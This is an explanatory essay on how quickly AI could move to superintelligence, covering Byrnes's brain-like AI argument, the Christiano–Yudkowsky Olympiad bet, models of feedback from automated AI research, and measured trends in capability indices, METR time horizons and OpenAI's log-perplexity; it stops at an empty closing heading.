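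Byrnes begins his case with the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units. He regards it as one general learning method that starts out knowing almost nothing. The method can't be too complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into our genome. Yet this method allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets with no further change to their biology. He thinks language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and make up for it with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

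Byrnes gives rough figures for how little the new method would need:

- Compute: perhaps one consumer gaming chip, even for training. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, and he expects a human-level system of the new kind to need a thousandth of that.
- Labour: between 0 and 30 person-years to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. The forecast *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions.
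- Time: at most about two years from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence.
- Date: probably 5 to 25 years from 2025.

Byrnes explains the most surprising figure, the one for labour, by how the two kinds of system learn. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games without human examples. Getting to human level would take most of the effort, and going beyond it would take little more than extra training. Since customers already have language models, hardly anyone would notice the new method until it could do something those models couldn't, and by then it would be nearly finished. Byrnes's argument, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't rely on AI improving itself, because he thinks the decisive step will already be over by the time an AI is excellent at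 AI research.

One reader, who expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, argues that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick results. Thirty pages would be enough to explain the core of a language model, but developers still needed years to get from there to today's systems. The reader also expects early versions of the new method to waste compute. Somebody with a much larger cluster would therefore train a system that automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Byrnes accepts that early versions would work badly, but he doesn't think they would do anything that language models can't.

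The same reader expected developers to combine the new method with language models, so that the gains would come in stages. Byrnes doubts that the two would mix well. He compares training by imitation to a device in your head that makes you repeat a puzzling remark in similar situations, which would make it harder to understand the remark than if you simply asked what it meant. The reader answered that imitation can teach more than repetition, since training on miscellaneous code improves language models at many other tasks, and that people also learn from one another's example.

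They also disagreed about AlphaZero. The reader estimated that multiplying its compute by ten raised it by 2 to 4 standard deviations among human Go players, where one standard deviation is the typical distance from the average. Going from a skilled amateur to far above the world champion would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute. This is a serious obstacle for a project that already fills a data centre. But if Byrnes is right about the gaming chip, the project would need at most 300 chips, which a small company can afford. Much of his argument therefore depends on his compute estimate, which he bases largely on his opinions about what the brain is calculating, since nobody has a working system to measure.

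Another reader argued that evolution makes only small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's method must consist of many separately useful parts. A third compared the problem to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. AI researchers could be in that position if they are copying the brain.

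I see two further difficulties for Byrnes's scenario. First, a cheap method is easy to copy. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to use it once it is known, so the discoverer stays ahead only if takeoff is faster than the copying or the method stays secret. Second, he expected language models to remain research aids comparable to programming software. METR's finding that unreleased models account for much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic suggests that they are becoming more than that. Byrnes anticipates this objection and says his scenario would hold even if language models discovered the new method themselves. But the discovery would then most likely happen at a company with the best language models and a great deal of compute, rather than in a basement.

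### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a question that could show which of them was right before takeoff began, because the world Yudkowsky expects can look just like the one Christiano expects until the last moment. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano reports in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that he gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

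Yudkowsky won. In 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes Wei as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two four-and-a-half-hour sessions and no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It had been unclear whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of the year. On the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that he had meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to "yes", and he confirmed the result.

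Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%, so the win should double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's model. Someone who had trusted the two models equally would now favour his at 2 to 1, or 67%. Had no AI won gold, the odds would have moved to 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1, in Christiano's favour. This calculation assumes that each forecast was carefully derived from a whole theory, but Christiano had thought about his for a few hours and Yudkowsky for less. One commenter suggested a factor of only 1.05, which would move an even split to 51%.

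Christiano had also written in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Yet he thought the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automatic theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Luck also mattered, because in some years a contestant can win gold by solving four of the six problems, and AI developers had four contests in which to get a favorable set.

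Questions closer to the main disagreement are harder to settle. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a 25% chance that automation would bring four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, and offered to bet on it. Yudkowsky would be very unlikely to win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

How the gold medal was won may be more informative than how early it came. Wei said that his team hadn't used a narrow method designed for the Olympiad. AI had advanced faster than Christiano expected, but Google also reached gold at the same contest, and both companies used language models, the kind of system they were already selling.

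## How do gains on many tasks feed back into AI research?

A company can use its AI models to improve the next ones in two ways. It can sell them and spend the money on compute, or it can use them directly for AI research, which doesn't require customers. Both create a feedback loop, because the improved models can be used in the same way.

### Revenue and research labour

In the economic loop, useful products earn revenue, the revenue buys compute, and the compute yields better models, which make the products more useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) adds that economic activity also generates data that improves models. A developer that depends on this loop has a strong reason to sell something close to its best model, because its customers can move to a rival that does.

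Models help develop their successors by writing code, running experiments and suggesting ideas. They can do this before anyone outside the company has used them. A developer could therefore keep its best models private and continue improving them, as long as it had funding for the chips.

Funding for AI development needn't come from customers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI laboratories finance most of their spending from outside investment and a smaller part from revenue. In the economic loop, developers therefore depend on the sales investors expect later as well as on current sales. A company could hold back its best model for a year if its investors thought the delay would pay off, and a government could fund a project without expecting any sales.

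Cunningham and colleagues also separate narrow capabilities, which help people improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which make AI useful across the economy. The research loop can run on narrow capabilities alone. A model might become very good at making training cheaper, where a computer can quickly check each result, while improving much more slowly at the messier work of running a hospital. AI research would then speed up while the rest of the economy hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than both kinds of capability accelerating.

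The last system before superintelligence might be valuable mainly to AI developers. That possibility weakens Christiano's premise that an AI slightly worse than superintelligence would already be worth a great deal to the economy. But skill at AI research may not stay separate from broader ability for long. An AI searching for narrow improvements could discover a way to learn new tasks from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

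### When AI does part of the research

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a research project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days would now take 28, with 8 days for the faster work and 20 for the rest, so it would run about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never run more than 5 times as fast.

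In general, if AI makes a share s of the work f times faster, the whole runs 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ f) times as fast:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

If AI does research tasks a hundred times faster than people, raising its share of the work from 50% to 80% speeds up research by a factor of about 2.4, and raising it from 95% to 100% speeds it up by a factor of about six. A steady advance through the tasks of AI research therefore brings modest gains for a long time and very large ones near the end. This progress is gradual in that the stages happen in order, but the last few could go by quickly.

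Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI can do 95% of human researchers' tasks, the researchers can concentrate on the remaining 5%, which then get twenty times as much human effort. A laboratory could approach the limit of 20 in the table this way, but only if twenty times as many people can usefully share the remaining tasks.

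The table also assumes that a laboratory can't make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, but in practice it sometimes can. A team that lacks good judgement about which program to write might write ten and see which works best. Economists use a number called ρ (rho) to describe how easily one kind of work can replace another. When ρ is positive, different kinds can largely replace one another. When it is negative, the scarcest kind limits how much the others can contribute, more so the lower ρ is.

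*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) used a formula of this type. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson set ρ at −0.5, based on the most similar cases elsewhere in the economy. The table corresponds to a ρ of −1. With Davidson's value, the research project in the example runs (0.8 × 10^−0.5 + 0.2)^−2 = 4.9 times as fast, and the maximum speedup rises from 5 to 25 times. Neither value of ρ comes from measurements of AI research, so the true limit could be well above or below these figures.

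The share of tasks that only people can do will also change. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology shrinks this share and lets each unit of compute do more research. If the share falls from 20% to 10%, the limit in the table rises from 5 to 10. Extra speed on the other 80% of tasks could not raise that limit. The most useful advance at that stage may therefore be an AI that can do a new kind of task, even if it does the old ones no faster.

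*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay that doubts AI will become godlike overnight, predicts that AI will take on progressively harder research tasks. Complex, unfamiliar problems that need several levels of planning would probably come last. The essay expects the transition to take years, if not decades, but it also explains why AI might suddenly become good at a particular task. If a poor planner uses twice as many steps as necessary and takes twice as long over each, the job takes four times as long. A modest improvement in ability can therefore take AI from failing hopelessly at a task to doing it easily, and the share of research that AI can do may rise in uneven steps.

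### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson simulated the two loops together. He estimated how much harder it is to train an AI that could automate all cognitive tasks than one that could automate 20% of them, and then how long developers would take to get from 20% to 100%.

He measured the distance in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it. If a better algorithm reaches the same ability with half the calculations, every chip is worth twice as much. The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

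effective compute = software quality × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 if software quality doubles, chips do 1.5 times as many calculations per dollar, and the developer spends twice as much.

Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Astral Codex Ten calls the reasoning behind this estimate hand-wavy. His reasoning includes comparisons between the brains of more and less able people, and between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which were about a hundredfold apart.

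He then estimated how long takeoff would last, adding complications one at a time:

| What the estimate includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple calculation | 8 |
| Human investment with further bottlenecks | 12 |
| The same, with AI speeding up research and economic growth | 5 |
| Many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities | 3 (median) |

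In his best-guess scenario, feedback from AI shortens takeoff from about 12 years to 5. The median simulated takeoff is even shorter, partly because in some simulations AI research is easier to automate than other work. Takeoff takes less than 0.8 years in the fastest tenth of simulations and more than 12.5 years in the slowest tenth.

In most of the takeoffs that last less than a year, the gap is small and the largest training run at first uses only a small share of the world's AI chips. A developer can then cross much of the gap by combining more of the existing chips, without waiting for better ones. Davidson's model is continuous throughout, but in such a case a well-funded project could leave the others behind.

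The model also forecasts economic output, but the durations in the table describe what AI could do, whether or not firms have started using it. Davidson counts a task as one AI "could readily automate" if automating it would be profitable and organisations could do so within a year by making it a priority. He left out most delays in adopting AI. If AI research proves much easier to automate than other work, AI will already be doing most AI research by the time it could automate 20% of other tasks. The feedback loop in AI research could therefore be strong before ordinary firms have changed much.

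Some of the model's assumptions favour gradual progress. Davidson assumed that the methods of 2020 would lead to human-level AI with enough compute, and that better algorithms would only reduce the amount needed. This excludes the sort of new method that Byrnes expects. He also left out data as an input. But when Astral Codex Ten tried other settings in the online version, most of them moved the date without removing the acceleration. The acceleration disappeared if researchers could hardly share work, or if bottlenecks dominated. It also disappeared under the "conservative" settings, and Astral Codex Ten couldn't identify why.

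### When AI does all the research

Once AI can do every research task, a developer can have far more researchers than any company employs today, because training a model takes much more compute than running a copy of it. Astral Codex Ten quotes an estimate of how much this could speed up research. If 20,000 good researchers take two years to double the quality of AI software, a doubling requires 40,000 researcher-years. It might require 4 million by the time human-level AI arrives, because people will have already made the easier discoveries. A developer might then use a tenth of its training compute to run 100 million AI researchers. They would finish that much work in about two weeks if they shared it perfectly, and the estimate allows a month.

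Eth and Davidson note that the first AI able to do all AI research may have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand experts. But the same chips would do more work as the software became more efficient.

Progress speeds up if the number of AIs doing research grows faster than improvements get harder to find, and slows down if it grows more slowly. In Eth and Davidson's example, one AI writes a research paper a month, and two papers make it efficient enough for the same chips to run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up even though each doubling needs more papers than the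 last.

A standard model of economic growth expresses this more generally. Let A be the level of AI software and L the amount of research labour:

growth rate of A = constant × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once. Twice as much labour makes progress 2^λ times as fast. If λ is 1, the speed doubles. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because the researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time the software doubles in quality, the percentage rate at which the same amount of labour improves it falls by a factor of 2^β.

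With a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as good provides twice as much AI research labour. L is then proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ ÷ β is greater than 1. The ratio r measures the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

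The table compares three values of λ when β is 1, assuming that the first doubling takes a month:

| λ | r | Time each doubling takes, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 months |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With λ at 1.2, the formula gives infinite progress after 7.7 months, which can't happen, so r would have to fall before then. With λ at 0.8, progress slows but still reaches the thousandfold improvement in under two years. An r just below 1 would therefore still leave little time to prepare.

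A λ of 1.2 is a useful illustration but hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that λ is at most 1, so r can exceed 1 only if β is below 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87. Progress speeds up whenever r exceeds 1, but how sharply it does so depends on λ − β.

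### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected several estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

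These figures measure efficiency, so they miss some other kinds of progress. Eth and Davidson thought that better ways of using a finished model might as much as double r, and that new abilities might plausibly double it again. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute, and the question was what AI could do with a fixed supply. They put the probability of accelerating progress from software alone at 30% to 60%.

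The measured figures lean towards acceleration, but the final range extends proportionally as far below 1 as above it and depends heavily on adjustments that nobody has measured. Starting from a doubling time of one month, software would become about 30 times better in a little under a year if r were 0.7, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the current pace of AI progress. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

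The acceleration would also have to end at some point, because a fixed set of chips can't support unlimited intelligence. Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to that limit separately from r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to lie just above human level, in which case a project might accelerate briefly and gain little. The largest training runs already use more calculations than a human brain likely performs by adulthood, so AI could probably learn much more efficiently.

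### The need for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how serious this problem would be. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily labour can take the place of compute. It contains the same information as ρ, since σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). With a fixed supply of compute, the conditions for runaway progress are:

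- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must be greater than β. If labour counts for half, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, since human researchers could then have set off the explosion without any help from AI.

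One estimate of σ is based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more compute per employee. This suggests that they were replacing labour with compute, and the resulting estimate of σ was about 2.6.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting experiments close to the size of the newest models instead of raw compute. The newest models had grown so much that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. On this measure, σ was about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. This result nearly rules out a runaway acceleration on fixed hardware, which the estimate based on raw compute allows.

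With only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, the data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its main models. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their near-zero estimate badly wrong. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't go directly into released models. The higher estimate of σ is also uncertain. It fell from 2.6 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

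Eth and Davidson describe several ways to make progress despite a shortage of compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could plan experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

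But some discoveries may help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. If better algorithms help only those with enough compute, automating research would produce ideas that a project with fixed hardware couldn't use. The gap may instead exist because researchers concentrated on large models, expecting to have more compute each year. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute might find different improvements.

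Training also takes time. If every new model needs two months of training, a laboratory can produce only six generations a year, however many researchers it has. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If the first run took two months and each later run took three-quarters as long as the one before, all the runs together would take eight months. If each took nine-tenths as long, the total would be 20 months. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an acceleration, though they accept that it could prevent one.

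A separate project's prospects depend heavily on whether labour can replace compute in AI research. If it can, the project could pull ahead inside a single data centre using only its own models. If it can't, the project must keep buying chips, and it will need customers or very patient backers to pay for them.

### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any more human researchers, compute or other outside inputs. AI doesn't have to do all the research for this to happen, and AI that did all of it could still fall short if ideas became harder to find quickly enough. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Their condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1:

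returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

They set the returns to research at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort had been growing about threefold a year. From past models, they estimated the last quantity at 6.5, so a threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. The acceleration is therefore self-sustaining if one extra ECI point increases research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

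To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compared two Claude models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three quantities gives about 0.56, well short of 1.

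The calculation is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. It also applies only to labour, which is one of several inputs to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises the total by about 1.6 times, or roughly 3% per point.

However, Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. If research effort grew only threefold, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each point is growing. Their conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it gives little reason to be confident about the next few years.

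The 0.56 covers only the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that when better AI also earns money for compute and data, the strengths of the different loops add together. Two loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration could therefore do so together. If the research loop stood at 0.56, the economic loops would need to contribute another 0.44. There is little evidence of their strength, and they work more slowly because chips and data centres take time to build. A project that stopped selling its models would lose this contribution unless investors or a government replaced the revenue.

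## Do the measurements show steady progress, jumps or acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues based their calculation of the feedback in AI research on two Claude models. Longer records come from scores that combine many tests, from the length of the tasks that models can finish, and from how well models predict text. All of these point to faster progress than in 2023, but they give different dates for when the speed-up began.

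### Trends across many tasks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. For the ECI, Epoch AI gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best fit the models' actual results. Researchers can then compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the highest ECI score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The growth rate hasn't clearly changed since 2024. The record rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

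Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. It then tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

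If reasoning models caused the change, growth may have sped up once because of a new method, whereas a feedback loop in AI research should keep speeding it up. The two are hard to tell apart over a short period. At a constant 15 points a year, the ECI rises by 30 points in two years, while growth of 15 points in the first year and 20% more in the second gives a rise of 33. A single unusually good model could account for the difference.

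METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It times people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for that period. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, gives the newer doubling time as about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, and notes that the ECI has also risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as before. METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 was shorter, at 89 days, though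 a correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's tasks are all coding tasks, so the trend might not hold for other work.

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. Developers can expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it uses little of their compute. If its share of a fixed budget rises from 1% to 10% and then to 50%, its compute grows tenfold and then fivefold. After that, it can only double before it takes up the whole budget.

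The newest models are also too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. According to Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR couldn't put a firm upper limit on its ability, and nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A model with a horizon of 20 hours and one with a horizon of 200 might both solve nearly all of METR's tasks, so these measurements can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026.

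Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the much larger conclusion that many people draw from the trend, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, but much paid work isn't, and a model may improve at it more slowly.

Revenue is a rough measure of what models are worth outside tests. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if each company's growth rate stays the same. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1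 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

Todd also considers other explanations for Mythos's large gain. It might have been a fluke or the result of a one-off increase in compute, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period. Each would put Mythos above the old trend without making later models improve any faster.

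### Why single benchmarks jump

Scores on a single benchmark can rise from near zero to a high level in about a year. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, the organisers reported that OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, had scored 76%, or 88% with far more compute.

A jump like this doesn't require a jump in ability. The ECI assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

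score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

The number k is the steepness. It is high if the questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can then probably answer most of the others. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a k of 0.4, steady progress of 15 ECI points a year produces these scores:

| Time | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 135 | 0.2% |
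| 6 months | 142.5 | 5% |
| 12 months | 150 | 50% |
| 18 months | 157.5 | 95% |
| 24 months | 165 | 99.8% |

The score rises from 5% to 95% in a year, although ability never speeds up. If the questions varied more in difficulty, so that k was 0.2, the same rise would take two years.

Developers can make the rise steeper by training for a particular benchmark or letting the model use more compute on each question. OpenAI did both for o3, which it had trained partly on ARC-AGI-1's public practice puzzles. A sudden rise on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one project is about to get far ahead of the others. A sudden rise in the ECI would be stronger evidence, because the index combines benchmarks of varying difficulty, some of which are always on the steep part of the curve.

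But the speed at which a particular ability improves can matter a great deal. Models may take less than a year to go from hardly ever succeeding to nearly always succeeding at breaking into computer networks or designing a better training algorithm. Christiano's argument depends on the overall value of AI rising smoothly, which is compatible with an S-shaped curve for each ability. These steep rises do, however, leave people less time to prepare for any one ability.

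### OpenAI's log-perplexity series

In a November 2026 post for OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure, log-perplexity, that the company had previously kept private. It shows how badly a model predicts the next token, a piece of text that is usually a word or part of one. The tester runs the model on text it hasn't trained on and records the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), so lower is better. If a model gives the right token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, the average is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04.

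Pachocki's figures come from a test set based on OpenAI's internal code. The table's third column converts them into the typical probability each model gave the right token, e^(−log-perplexity), assuming the usual natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities Pachocki mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
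| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, an improvement of 0.15 per token makes the correct text about 3.3 million (e^15) times as probable.

OpenAI's staff had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. When they upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it started to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results, and it solved one question after another that he and his colleagues had long thought about. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

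A smooth measure can hide an abrupt change like this because it averages over everything the model predicts. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the closing bracket at the end of an expression. Suppose 1% of tokens require insight, and a new model raises the probability of getting each of those right from 1% to 50%. Average log-perplexity falls by only 0.01 × ln(50), or about 0.04, which is half the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

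Small gains in accuracy per step also produce large gains in success on long tasks. A proof with 50 steps fails if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 8% of such proofs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 61%.

Nobody could have predicted the mathematical results from the curve. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at those values, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. A developer may be able to forecast its next model's log-perplexity fairly well and still be surprised by what the model can do.

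Pachocki thinks the same could happen in AI research, with a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He accepts that AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but argues that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. His forecast combines parts of the gradual and separate-project views. The models would improve along a smooth curve, but one developer could suddenly obtain many new ideas before anyone else knew of them.

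thezvi isn't convinced that lower log-perplexity caused the mathematical results. Models have been improving in many ways at once, so any measure of progress would have reached a new value at about the time the results appeared. Much would depend on whether other developers' models gained the same ability at a similar value.

### What log-perplexity leaves out

Pachocki acknowledges four limits to the measure. Companies use different test sets and training data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses gains made outside pretraining, including those from step-by-step reasoning. It also can't fall to zero, because nobody could predict every token of real text, and the lowest possible value is unknown.

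The unknown minimum affects how large recent gains appear. If the minimum is 0.5, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same step removes 58%. Close to the minimum, the curve could flatten even while the models' abilities were still improving quickly.

Someone tracking only log-perplexity would have concluded that progress had almost stopped during the years when the ECI rose faster. According to thezvi, log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Over most of that period, the ECI rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. OpenAI was improving its models mainly through reasoning and training after pretraining.

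Log-perplexity has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. It dropped a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and was lower still for OpenAI's next internal model. The pretraining curve therefore bent sharply in 2026, about two years after the ECI changed pace.

thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about trends in AI, worries that the shape of this curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of test data is small. With a small test set, a few files that happen to suit the newer models could have a noticeable effect on the average. thezvi thinks an artefact is possible but doubts that it explains the result.

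GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which makes their log-perplexities harder to compare. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with values of −ln(p) that add up to 250. If the first model divides the page into 250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.00. If the second uses 230 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.09, so it looks worse. This could have hidden some progress after GPT-4, but it can't explain a fall among models that divide text the same way.

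Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, divided into tokens the same way, and obtained 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said this put the model in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggests comparing more companies by measuring error per byte of text instead of per token.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

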